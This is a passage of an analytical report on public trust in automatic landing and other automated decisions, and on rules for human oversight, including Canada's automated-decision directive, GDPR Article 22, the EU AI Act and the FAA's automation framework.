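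General-purpose AI agents are much harder to certify than a camera that detects runways. The same agent may write software and book flights, so nobody can list all the conditions it will meet, and there are no equivalents of the touchdown limits for judging its results. Developers can at least test whether an agent does only what its user has authorised, and they would be right to hold back one that did not reliably pass. But passing would be much weaker evidence than an autoland certificate, because the authorised scope changes with every task, and a monitor can enforce only the limits that someone has written down.

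## What passengers and the public will accept

Even if a regulator certified a learning system for landing, few passengers might be willing to fly with it. Most people tell pollsters they want a human in charge. But their answers vary with the wording of the question, and saying they would refuse to fly doesn't reliably predict what they will do at the airport.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

In April 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,220 British adults online for NATS, the main provider of air traffic control in the UK. NATS's *Public sees aviation as vital to UK economy and global connectivity* (2026) reports that 76 percent were uncomfortable with AI managing air traffic control without human oversight. A year earlier, half of the 1,217 adults Ipsos surveyed supported using AI to manage air traffic and routes, according to NATS's *Aviation Index 2025* (2025).

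The 2026 result concerns AI with no human oversight, so it doesn't show that people turned against AI within a year. Many people may accept AI in a control room as long as somebody watches it. In the 2025 survey, 48 percent named too little human oversight as a drawback of AI in transport, while only 19 percent named better personal safety, such as fewer accidents, as an advantage. The public therefore puts a lot of faith in human supervision, which was unreliable in the monitoring experiments.

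Driverless cars offer better evidence of how experience changes opinions, because people can already ride in them. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 71 percent of 5,119 US adults surveyed in February 2026 would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable in a driverless car. Among those who had ridden in one, 40 percent said they would be very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5 percent of those who had not.

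People who already liked the idea were probably more likely to try it, so the ride may explain only part of that gap. Cox Automotive, a company that serves the car trade, asked riders whether their opinion had changed, and 83 percent said it had improved, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). But about one in five people in Cox's survey had ridden in a robotaxi, four times the share in Pew's, so its sample may have been unusually keen on new cars. Neither survey can show how a frightened person would feel after a ride they did not choose.

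### Boarding an airliner without pilots

Older surveys asked about airliners with no pilot aboard, or only one. The best-known is by the investment bank UBS; *1 in 2 People Say They Won’t Fly In a Fully Automated Aircraft* (Nusca, 2017) and Fox News both describe it. *Public not so scared of autonomous aircraft* (Creedy, 2019) reports one by Ansys, which sells simulation software to companies developing autonomous vehicles. Unions commissioned the others in the table. The results appear in press releases from ALPA (2018, 2024) and AIPA, an Australian pilots' union (2023), and in a Fortune opinion piece by ALPA's president (2024).

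| Sponsor and year | Who answered | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, 2017 | 8,000 air passengers | Would you board a plane without a pilot? | 54% no, 17% yes | Fox News |
| ALPA, 2018 | Americans | Would you be comfortable on a plane without pilots? | 81% no | ALPA |
| Ansys, 2019 | 22,041 adults in Europe, Asia and the US | Would you fly in an autonomous aircraft? | 58% within ten years, 70% in their lifetime | Creedy |
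| AIPA, 2023 | 1,022 Australian adults | How safe would you feel with one pilot instead of two or more? | 89% less safe | AIPA |
| Transport workers' federation (ITF), 2024 | People worldwide | Would you be comfortable on a plane without a pilot? | 76% no | ALPA |
| ALPA, by 2024 | US adults | How would remotely operated planes make you feel? | Nearly 80% less safe | Fortune |

The questions are paraphrased, but they still show why the results differ so much. UBS asked about boarding a plane now, whereas Ansys let people imagine technology that had improved for ten years or more. It is also unclear what kind of plane UBS's respondents were refusing to board, because Nusca calls it remote-controlled, which would mean it had a pilot on the ground, while Fox News describes one that flies without any human help.

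Most of the sponsors had an interest in the results. The unions oppose smaller crews, and Ansys benefits if companies build autonomous aircraft. UBS had little reason to exaggerate people's reluctance, because its report promoted the savings from pilotless planes, which it estimated at $35 billion a year. Its result is good evidence that many passengers disliked the idea in 2017, even with cheaper fares.

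In the Ansys survey, more than 80 percent of people aged 18 to 24 were willing to fly in an autonomous aircraft, compared with 45 percent of those aged 65 or older. Acceptance will rise if the younger group keep their opinions as they age, but they may become more cautious, and a single survey cannot show which will happen.

Fewer than 10 percent of the Ansys respondents knew how much of a flight the autopilot already handles. When told that a pilot had controlled only the first and last ten minutes of their most recent flight, 36 percent said they would feel safer on an autonomous plane. This suggests that information can reassure some passengers, but this information was misleading, because pilots supervise the autopilot for the rest of the flight.

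People are less opposed to removing one pilot than to removing both. Stewart and Harris (2019), in *Passenger Attitudes to Flying on a Single-Pilot Commercial Aircraft*, surveyed 117 people in Britain, and about 46 percent said they would take a short flight with one pilot. They also summarise experiments by Rice and Winter of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, in which passengers preferred two pilots in the cockpit, then one pilot with ground support, then an aircraft without a pilot.

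Stewart and Harris cite two American surveys in which willingness to fly without a pilot rose from 10.5 percent in 2003 to 34.8 percent in 2015. Different researchers ran the surveys, so some of the increase may come from differences in their methods.

### Who people trust, and whom they blame

Experiments can separate the effect of the autopilot from the effect of the wording by giving similar people descriptions that differ only in who is flying. For the conference poster *From Fear to Trust*, Wynns and Amir first asked 885 people how safe they would feel in 12 situations on a flight. Some descriptions mentioned a human pilot, some an autopilot, and some neither. People were most averse to the autopilot at night and in poor visibility, the conditions in which autoland helps most.

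Two further experiments, with 2,431 people in total, described an airliner landing at night in fog. People again felt less safe if the autopilot was flying. The effect did not depend on their general anxiety, their education or how much they had flown. This suggests that familiarity with flying does not reduce the distrust, although frequent flyers may know no more about autoland than anyone else.

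In a fourth experiment, with 1,208 people, describing the pilot and autopilot as a team made the landing feel safer than describing the autopilot alone. Wynns and Amir attribute this to people picturing the pilot as taking an active part instead of sitting back. Passengers' distrust of autopilots may therefore be partly a distrust of inactive pilots.

*Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions* (Mei, Cannon and colleagues, 2025) compared air traffic control with driving. The main sample of 988 people was representative of the UK by age, gender and race. Each participant read about one of three arrangements, in which the AI was a tool for a human operator, a trainee acting under human supervision, or a manager in full control. They then rated the human and the AI from 1 to 10. One of the researchers works for NATS, which has an interest in how the public sees AI.

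People trusted humans more than the AI under all three arrangements. When the AI was only a tool, trust was about 8.8 for human controllers and 6.3 for the AI. For driving, the figures were 7.7 and 5.9.

When the participants considered a failure under their arrangement, they generally blamed the AI more than the human. They blamed the human more when the AI was a trainee and its supervisor had failed to step in. The public may therefore blame a pilot who misses an autopilot's mistake more than the autopilot. That makes it easy for a manufacturer to shift blame onto the pilot, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

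### Aversion to algorithms, and appreciation of them

Psychologists call the tendency to prefer a person to a more accurate algorithm "algorithm aversion". In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as predicting from business students' applications how well they would do. Participants then chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's. The model was more accurate, but people who had watched it make forecasts, including wrong ones, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

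The same three researchers later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Passengers cannot adjust a landing, but they may feel better if a pilot can do it for them. If so, a pilot's ability to override the autopilot could reassure passengers far more than it improves their safety.

Other experiments found the opposite tendency. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore had people estimate quantities such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice and let them revise their answers. People followed the advice more closely if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Professional forecasters relied on algorithms less and were less accurate as a result.

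The two sets of results are compatible because Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail, and even Dietvorst's participants were more willing to use the model before they saw it make mistakes. A wrong guess at somebody's weight is also much less serious than a bad landing.

Hardly any passengers have seen autoland make a mistake, so algorithm aversion in Dietvorst's sense does not explain why they distrust it. That aversion may better predict what would happen after a widely reported accident. Mei and colleagues tested something similar by asking participants how much they would trust each operator after a mistake that had since been fixed. When the AI was a tool, trust fell by about 1.5 points for human controllers and 1.3 for the AI. In driving, it fell by 1.0 for the human and 1.2 for the AI.

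Their paper concludes that such mistakes lower ratings of AI more than ratings of humans, but in the figures for air traffic control, the drop was slightly larger for humans. A human controller who had made a mistake still scored 7.3, a full point above an AI that had not made one. These people seem to have distrusted the AI from the beginning, so hiding its errors would not have solved the problem.

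### How aviation professionals see it

People who work in aviation have doubts about automation too. Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, reports an EASA survey of 231 aviation professionals, which closed in January 2024. They rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7 in eight imaginary situations. In one, an AI system could take over during a difficult approach and start a go-around by itself. The average rating was 4.46, and acceptance was the lowest of the three at 4.27, just above the midpoint of 4.

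Berlenga interprets the average near the middle as a sign that the professionals found it hard to take a position. It could also result from a split between those who liked the idea and those who hated it.

Professionals had reservations about a system that can only break off a landing, even though a go-around is usually the cautious choice. At Munich, an earlier go-around would have kept the aircraft out of the grass. But a needless one uses fuel and can bring the aircraft close to departing traffic, and this system would take the decision away from the pilot. The professionals were even less comfortable with an AI system that replaced air traffic controllers, rating it 3.62, because they expected to lose the skills they would need if it failed.

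The respondents also disagreed with how the public assigns blame. In a case about working alongside an AI system, they most often held the organisation that deployed it accountable (39 percent of answers) and least often the person using it (6 percent). They may have been protecting themselves, since they would be the ones using such systems. The sample was also far from random, because respondents had to have a link to AI and about three-quarters worked with it directly.

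### What people say and what they do

Nobody can yet compare these answers with behaviour, because no airline sells tickets for an airliner without pilots. Passengers do experience automatic landings, but on planes with two pilots, and Nusca writes that most do not realise planes can land themselves. Passengers who do not know that the autopilot is landing have not agreed to it, so these landings do not prove that people already accept automation, although some claim they do.

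People's stated fear can still overstate how often they will avoid flying. The Points Guy's *Fear of flying* (2026) describes a YouGov survey in which 46 percent of US air travellers were somewhat or very nervous about flying. Of those with any fear, 38 percent had changed their plans because of it. Nine percent had cancelled a trip, nine percent had delayed one, and 20 percent had travelled some other way. Most frightened people flew as planned, but losing even a tenth of its passengers would be a noticeable loss for an airline.

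Stewart and Harris found a similar gap in their focus groups. Most comments about single-pilot airliners were wary, yet half of the 18 participants said they would fly on one. Several would do so for a cheaper ticket, and one said that good meals and a reclining chair would ease their safety concerns. An airline could probably fill some pilotless flights by cutting fares or improving the food, so full cabins would be weak evidence that passengers trusted the aircraft for good reasons.

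### Whether distrust should limit the use of a safe system

If most people still do not want a landing system that has met a demanding standard, one response is for airlines to explain when they use autoland, what the pilots do meanwhile and how often the pilots have to take over. If passengers fear autoland most in fog, when it is most useful, their fear is a poor guide to the danger. Banning it would close foggy airports without protecting anyone from a dangerous system.

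Such information has to be accurate even when it is not reassuring. The description of a human-autopilot team made people feel safer partly because they worried less about inattentive pilots, but the monitoring experiments suggest that this worry is justified. An airline that used the description without making sure its crews were well prepared would encourage more trust than the system deserved. The aim should be calibrated trust, which sometimes means telling people to be more careful.

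Others argue that distrust should limit what airlines may do, because the passengers bear the risk while the airline saves the money. This is a strong argument for letting people refuse to fly without a pilot, since a passenger who understands the figures may still want somebody in the cockpit who will also die if the landing goes wrong. It is a weaker argument for stopping others from taking pilotless flights, provided that those who object have a reasonable alternative.

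Many people would have no choice about pilotless aircraft. If the only airline on a route removed its pilots, a passenger who objected would have to stay at home. People under the flight path would be exposed to the risk without having bought a ticket. CzechCrunch's *Autonomní letectví zažívá boom* predicts that pilotless aircraft will spread first in cargo, where passengers' reluctance does not matter. That would build experience without putting passengers at risk, but it would not remove the need to consult the public, because a cargo plane can still crash into a house. For people who cannot opt out, the decision should rest with a public authority that has to listen to them.

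The public also has to trust that authority. AP-NORC's *Most continue to view air travel as a safe mode of transportation* reports a February 2025 poll in which Americans were most confident in pilots to keep flying safe and least confident in federal agencies. Fifty-five percent had at least moderate confidence in the agencies, down from 62 percent in 2024. The fall came from Democrats, whose party had just lost the presidency, so confidence in a regulator seems to depend partly on politics. A certificate may therefore persuade fewer people than a recommendation from pilots, whose unions oppose removing them from the cockpit.

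EASA plans to survey the general public in 2026 about AI in aviation. The survey will cover five situations, including the automatic landing of drones but not of airliners, according to Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?*. Systems will need certification however much public support they have, and EASA will also consider ethics and users' trust before introducing one that is technically safe. This is sensible, because a popular system can still be dangerous, and people may object to a safe one over a problem that the safety figures do not cover, such as unclear accountability.

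### Whether machines should have to be safer than people

In Cox's survey, 64 percent of people who had never ridden in a robotaxi wanted driverless cars to be "significantly safer" than human drivers. Mei and colleagues asked a separate group of 301 people how much safer an AI operator would have to be before they would travel with it. On average, they wanted it to eliminate about 71 percent of the incidents that human drivers cause, and about 74 percent of those that controllers cause. If the AI prevented 74 percent of incidents, 26 percent would remain, so it would have to be

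1 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 3.8

times as safe as a human controller.

These figures are less precise than they look. The same people also answered on a second scale, where 100 percent meant safer than every human operator. Their average for driving was 72 percent, close to the 71 percent on the first scale, although being safer than 72 percent of drivers is a very different requirement from preventing 71 percent of accidents. They probably wanted a large safety margin without having a particular one in mind.

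Requiring machines to be at least as safe as people is appealing because a death caused by a machine is no worse than one caused by a person. Suppose that human operators cause 20 deaths a year, that a machine available now would cause ten, and that a machine four times as safe as people is ten years away. Keeping human operators until the better machine arrives would result in 100 more deaths than using the available one.

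That calculation holds only if the machine really is twice as safe. If its true accident rate could be four times the estimate, it might cause 40 deaths a year instead of ten. Requiring its estimated rate to be a quarter of the human rate would ensure that it was at least as safe as people, even if the estimate were wrong by that much. The public's demand for a margin is therefore reasonable while the evidence is limited, as it is for learning systems.

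Machines also tend to have faults in common. A software mistake can affect every aircraft that carries the software, as it did with the 737 MAX, whereas a tired pilot endangers only one aircraft. The Air Registration Board demanded more from automatic landing than from the equipment already in service, even though it had no survey to support doing so.

Neither argument justifies a permanent double standard. As landings accumulate, the safety estimate becomes more certain and the necessary margin for error shrinks. Insisting on the original margin would then start to cause avoidable deaths. People may still refuse to fly with a machine that is only slightly safer than a pilot, but a regulator would then need a better reason than uncertainty to forbid its use.

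## The rules proposed for algorithms and their overseers

A regulator that lets a machine make safety-critical decisions must also decide what the machine's makers and supervisors have to do. The most famous rules for intelligent machines come from fiction and do not cover either group. Later proposals range from unenforced principles to laws with large fines.

### Asimov's laws, and laws for the people behind the robot

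In the stories that Isaac Asimov began publishing in the 1940s, robots follow three laws. A robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey human orders unless this would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless this would break either of the other two. In many of the stories, robots apply the laws logically and still do the wrong thing.

In *Beyond Asimov*, Murphy and Woods (2009) explain why the laws would also fail as engineering rules. A robot cannot reliably recognise people or interpret what is happening around it, and it cannot tell whether its model of the world is correct. In Munich, autoland steered a working aircraft into the grass because the beam was distorted. A rule against harming people would not have helped, because nothing on board indicated a fault.

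A ban on all harm is also useless when every option carries some risk. An aircraft short of fuel above a foggy runway might crash whether it lands or goes around. Engineers cannot build a system that never allows harm, but they can design for a limit of one fatal accident in ten million landings.

The second law assumes that robots understand orders, which computers did badly in 2009. Software has improved so much since then that this objection mostly no longer applies. But the law still does not specify whose orders a robot must obey. If a captain told a robot to land and a controller told it to go around, it would have to disobey one of them.

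Murphy and Woods object most strongly to making the robot responsible for safety. Legally, a robot is a product, and its owner or manufacturer is liable for the harm it does. Their own first law therefore forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Designers should fit recorders, write a safety plan, and make the robot stop or return home if it loses its signal. Designers cannot excuse an accident by calling the disturbance unpredictable, because some disturbance is almost certain to occur.

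The second of the new laws requires a robot to respond to people according to their roles. A landing system should go around when the captain commands it but not when a passenger does. Emergency autoland does not fully meet this rule because it cannot follow a controller's instructions.

The third gives a robot enough independence to protect itself, provided that it can hand over control smoothly. Emergency autoland does not meet this condition either, because it gave the pilots over Colorado only full control or none. However, Murphy and Woods accept that even with a smooth handover, a pilot may have no right to override some of the aircraft's built-in limits when there is very little time to react, a position closer to Airbus's than to Billings's.

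These laws are a clear improvement on Asimov's because an engineer can act on them. But they don't make anyone responsible for checking compliance, and they don't define "highest standards", so some other rule must. Murphy and Woods suggest that developers imagine what a group of experts would write about their robot after an accident. This exercise could help developers who are already conscientious, but it would not stop careless ones.

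### Principles that nobody enforces

In 2017, participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, drew up 23 principles for artificial intelligence. Under the principle on human control, people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and the systems should serve goals that people have chosen. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, Conn (2017) asked researchers about this principle. The psychologist Joshua Greene replied that it was unclear how anyone could violate it, because people build AI systems and so have in some sense delegated every decision those systems make.

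Greene worried more about open-ended tasks. A manager who tells an employee to solve a problem does not have to rule out murder, but a flexible machine may lack such unstated assumptions. Landing is easier to delegate because engineers can specify nearly everything that counts as success.

The Asilomar principle covers who decides whether to use an algorithm but sets no standard for deciding well. An airline that approves autoland satisfies it, and so does an agency that knowingly adopts a bad program to judge benefit claims.

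The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its own AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They go further by calling for the people and organisations that develop or use an AI system to be accountable for its proper functioning, each according to their role. They also call for safe ways to override, repair or shut down a system that threatens to cause undue harm. Governments that sign up make a political commitment, but no inspector checks individual systems and no court can fine anyone for ignoring the principles, so they matter mainly if governments turn them into law.

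### When a Canadian official must decide

Canada's government has imposed enforceable duties on its own departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in effect since 2019, applies when software makes or supports an administrative decision (one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests).

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 institutions. Exceptions include the tax agency and the armed forces. The directive applies to simple rules as well as AI, even if an official makes the final decision. It therefore covers a program that summarises a benefit claim for an official, but not one that only checks whether the applicant has reached the legal minimum age, because that check requires no judgement.

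A department must complete a questionnaire when it starts designing the system and again before using it, and must publish the final result. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions measure risk, for up to 169 points, and 41 measure precautions, for up to 77. The score, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, determines which level of requirements applies.

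| Level | Score | Typical effect of a decision | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A human |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A human |

At Levels III and IV, people must also take part at defined points before the final decision. An outside expert must review a system at Level II or III, and at least two must review a system at Level IV. A department's most senior official approves systems at Level III, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, approves those at Level IV.

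Good precautions can lower the level. Suppose that a system for judging disability claims scores 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53 percent, which puts it at Level III. If the department scores at least 62 of the 77 points for precautions, it has passed the threshold of 80 percent, and the tool takes 15 percent off the risk score:

90 × 0.85 = 76.5, and 76.5 ÷ 169 ≈ 45 percent.

The system drops to Level II, and no official has to make the final decision. This is reasonable if the precautions make serious mistakes less likely or easier to correct. However, some of the points come from consulting colleagues and protecting privacy. These are worthwhile, but they do not make a wrongful refusal less harmful to the person refused.

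The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they do not know the right one. This is cautious for questions about precautions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for questions about risk it makes a poorly understood system look safer. Aviation authorities would not let a manufacturer treat an unknown failure rate as a low one.

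The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025 to improve transparency, testing and senior officials' accountability, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. A draft of the amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the rule that a human must make the final decision at the two highest levels. It also proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and every case in which an official overrides the software, and use these records to correct problems.

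Records of overrides would help show whether human review works, but a count alone can mislead. Suppose software judges 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. If officials correct 20 of those mistakes but reverse 30 correct decisions, 60 claims end up wrong, even though 50 overrides look like active supervision. To find out whether review reduces errors, a department would have to reinvestigate a random sample of claims, including ones on which the official and the software agreed.

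The Secretariat's chief information officer oversees compliance, and a department that breaks the directive can face sanctions under Canada's financial administration law. But each department answers the questionnaire about its own system. Publication and outside review make dishonest or careless answers easier to catch, but neither is equivalent to an aviation authority examining a manufacturer's evidence before certifying an aircraft.

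The directive also requires humans to make decisions at Levels III and IV, without requiring evidence that they improve those decisions. Green identified this gap in such policies. The rule applies to approvals as well as refusals, so a Canadian department could not copy the New Zealand accident insurer's plan at Level III. That plan lets an algorithm accept claims but never decline them, which is one of the safer ways to automate a benefits decision.

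### A right to avoid decisions made only by a machine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refusal of housing benefit would qualify. Both public bodies and private companies have to comply.

The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that EU or national law authorises. In the first two cases, the person can demand that a human intervene, express their view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. National data protection authorities enforce these rules and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

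The word "solely" makes the article easy to avoid. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, points out that human review in British data protection law is a safeguard and also determines whether a decision counts as solely automated. An agency that adds a human reviewer may therefore escape the restrictions, even if the reviewer rarely changes anything.

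Regulators and courts have tried to close this gap. Stevens & Bolton, another law firm, notes that the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, does not accept token human oversight as meaningful involvement. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if a lender relies heavily on it. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a reviewer who approved 500 recommendations considered them or only clicked. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that the ICO found many employers who said their recruitment software merely supported human decisions, although there was often no meaningful human involvement.

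Britain has since moved away from the EU's approach, replacing its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to general permission with safeguards. Organisations now have less incentive to add a token reviewer, because they no longer need one to make automated decisions lawful. The remaining safeguards also matter more, since more people may receive decisions that nobody looked at beforehand.

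Article 22 does not protect airline passengers during an automatic landing. Whether autoland flares or goes around affects everyone aboard, but it is not a decision about an individual based on personal data. Passengers have no right to ask for a human landing, and such a right would be absurd in fog, when a pilot might be unable to land.

### What the AI Act requires of human oversight

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as well as the decisions made with them. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The maker must build oversight into the system where technically feasible, or specify oversight measures for the "deployer", the Act's term for the organisation that will use the system.

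The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, spot unexpected behaviour, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system in a safe state, for instance with a stop button. The article also requires the system to let overseers remain aware of automation bias, a possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

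Legislators took the monitoring research into account, which is a good sign, but awareness is a weak remedy, as the failure of training and prompts in Mosier's experiment suggests. It would be better to require the maker to test how many of the system's serious errors typical overseers catch. For a benefits system, this would take a few dozen caseworkers and a set of claims whose correct outcomes are already known, which is much cheaper than hiring a flight simulator.

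Other articles require the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A separate provision covers certain systems that identify people from a distance. It requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing. The experiment with two-pilot crews suggests that the second person may believe the same false match as the first unless they check it independently.

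The makers of most high-risk systems, including those for benefits, assess their own compliance. National authorities supervise them and can fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Each country decides whether to fine its own public bodies, so a benefits agency might not face a fine.

None of these duties applies yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as employment and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance company, listed these dates while they were still provisional, and the amendment that postponed the duties entered into force in July 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026) attributes the delay largely to technical standards that were not ready, including the one on human oversight. Waiting for the standards makes sense, because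 an engineer cannot design for "effective" oversight without knowing how it will be tested. In the meantime, agencies can use such software without meeting the Act's oversight requirements, although the GDPR still applies.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises the EU's own institutions, has offered interim help in its *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026), which lets an institution rate how well developed its oversight is. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) recommends the checklist to companies too. It is for self-assessment and does not establish that an institution has complied with the law.

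Civil aviation is largely exempt from the Act. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the full set of high-risk requirements applies directly to products such as toys and medical devices, but only a limited part of the Act applies to aircraft, cars and trains. The Act instead requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI. Article 14 can therefore affect a camera-based landing system only indirectly, through EASA's proposed rules. Ordinary autoland probably falls outside the Act altogether, because it follows rules written by engineers, and the Act's definition of AI excludes such software.

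The exemption covers the aircraft and its equipment, but not everything an airline does. An airline that used AI to choose which pilots to hire would have to meet the requirements for AI used in employment.

Leaving aircraft to aviation regulators is sensible, because they already demand much stronger evidence than the Act does. A second set of inspectors who know less about flight control would add cost without making landings safer. But the arrangement depends on EASA finishing its rules.

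### Rules for tasks, not for autonomous aircraft

In the United States, the FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) instead starts from the idea that engineers automate particular tasks, not whole aircraft, so it treats "autonomous aircraft" as too broad a term to regulate. An aircraft might manage its fuel without help, need supervision to land, and rely on the pilot to look out for other traffic, so each task needs its own requirements.

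The framework sorts automation into four categories. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Category | What the automation and the pilot do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | The automation helps, but the pilot performs the task | A display that guides a pilot through a manual landing |
| Supervised | The automation performs the task, and the pilot monitors it and can take over | Autoland with a decision height |
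| Alternative | The automation needs no monitoring while it works, but the pilot may have to do the task in other conditions | A future landing system that crews need not watch in clear weather |
| Autonomous | The automation needs no monitoring, and the pilot has no means of doing the task | Control of the fuel mixture by FADEC |

Whether automation is supervised or autonomous affects how reliable the equipment must be and what the pilot has to know. Supervised automation can rely partly on the pilot, who therefore needs enough information and practice to step in. Autonomous automation must handle every possible operating condition because no one can step in. A manufacturer cannot call a system supervised to save money on reliability and also call it autonomous to save money on training.

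Autoland in dense fog does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The crew monitors the system, as in supervised automation, but supervised automation should also leave the pilot able to perform the task, and in dense fog a pilot without special guidance could only go around. The system is therefore close to autonomous for the landing itself, although the same equipment is supervised on a clear day. The FAA could solve this by assigning a category to each task in stated conditions.

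Emergency autoland's category also depends on the circumstances. The system has to work without supervision when the pilot is unconscious, but the pilots over Colorado were healthy and were supervising it.

Under the framework, the manufacturer must design for how pilots can be expected to behave, the pilot must conduct the flight safely with the equipment available, and the airline must support the pilot. Anyone who modifies the system takes over the manufacturer's responsibility for it. The FAA also wants one party to take responsibility for the whole system, including equipment on the ground. This would be useful for autoland, which depends on antennas that the aircraft's manufacturer does not control.

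The FAA also advises against describing automation as a person, and rejects words such as "teaming" and "assistant" because they can give pilots a false idea of what a system can do. Emanuilov and Dheu similarly criticized EASA's 2020 definition of AI for describing software as coming to its own conclusions. The FAA's advice is inconvenient for airline marketing, since Wynns and Amir found that talk of a team reassures passengers.

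The FAA offers the framework as a non-binding first step that it intends to refine with industry. Manufacturers, pilots and airlines remain subject to the existing certification and operating rules. The agency also admits that traditional ways of assessing failures do not account for the range of pilots' behaviour, and that nobody has a method for deciding which skills pilots no longer need. Until these gaps are filled, a regulator can classify a task as supervised without knowing how well pilots will supervise it.

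### Autoland and a benefits decision compared

The table compares the current rules for a certified autoland in fog with those for software that recommends refusing a disability benefit. The benefit entries draw on the Canadian directive and, where marked, the AI Act's future requirements.

| Duty | Autoland in fog | Benefits decision |
|---|---|---|
| Proof before use | A regulator examines failure analysis, simulations and test landings against numerical limits | The department tests for bias and publishes an impact assessment, with outside review from Level II; no maximum error rate |
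| Stated limits | Wind, visibility, runway and equipment limits in the manuals | New assessment if the system's function or scope changes; AI Act: instructions must state known limits |
| Override | The crew can disconnect or go around, but may be unable to land by hand | A human makes the final decision at Levels III and IV; AI Act: overseers can reject the output |
| Disclosure | Crews get the limits; nobody has to tell passengers | Notice before the decision from Level II, and reasons after a refusal |
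| Incident reporting | Crews and airlines report serious incidents, and independent investigators publish findings | The department monitors outcomes; AI Act: makers report serious incidents to a national authority |
| Named accountable party | The captain for the flight, with separate duties for the airline and manufacturer | A senior official in charge of the program; AI Act: the maker and the deployer |

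Aviation is much stricter about proof and investigation, while the rules for benefits give individuals more information and a way to challenge the result. Some of this difference is justified. A person who loses a benefit can appeal and perhaps get the money back, but no appeal can undo the harm from a crash. An airline passenger also gains little from being told that the next landing will be automatic, whereas a claimant needs to know why a claim was refused in order to contest the decision.

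The lack of a maximum error rate for benefits is harder to defend. An agency could set limits on how often its software wrongly refuses a claim and how often it wrongly pays one, then measure both in a random sample. This would take far fewer cases than testing a landing system. By the calculation used for landings, checking about 300 refusals and finding no mistakes would support a claim, at 95 percent confidence, that fewer than one in 100 is wrong. An agency could check that many in a few weeks.

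Benefits agencies could also copy aviation's independent investigations. If a faulty program refuses thousands of claims for the same reason, each claimant sees only their own refusal, and the appeals may go to different officials. An investigator who could examine all the refusals would find the shared cause much sooner.

Any standard for software should also apply to the officials it would replace. Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence* makes this point by satirically treating human judgement as a risky new technology that needs regulating. It cites pathologists who graded the severity of the same biopsies twice. Their two sets of grades had a correlation of only 0.63, when perfect consistency would give 1. An agency would be wrong to reject software for making errors in 4 percent of cases if its officials made them in 8 percent. However, the satire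 ignores the danger that one faulty program will repeat its mistake across thousands of cases.

### Conflicts over the right to override

The rules conflict most over whether a person must always be able to overrule the machine. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to provide ways to override and stop them. IFALPA wants pilots to be able to take full control of anything that affects the flight path. But the FAA's autonomous category describes tasks that the pilot has no way to perform, and crews must obey collision-avoidance instructions.

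Separating the ability to override from permission to do so removes some of the conflict. An airliner's crew can physically ignore a collision-avoidance instruction, although the rules forbid it. Article 14 governs what the designer must make possible, so a similar rule for users of a high-risk AI system could be compatible with it. The deployer would give its staff the means to overrule the system and tell them when not to do so.

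But this distinction does not help with FADEC, which gives the pilot no way to adjust the fuel mixture. A reasonable rule would require an override only where the person could realistically choose better than the machine. Article 14 leaves some room for this, because it requires its measures only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate.

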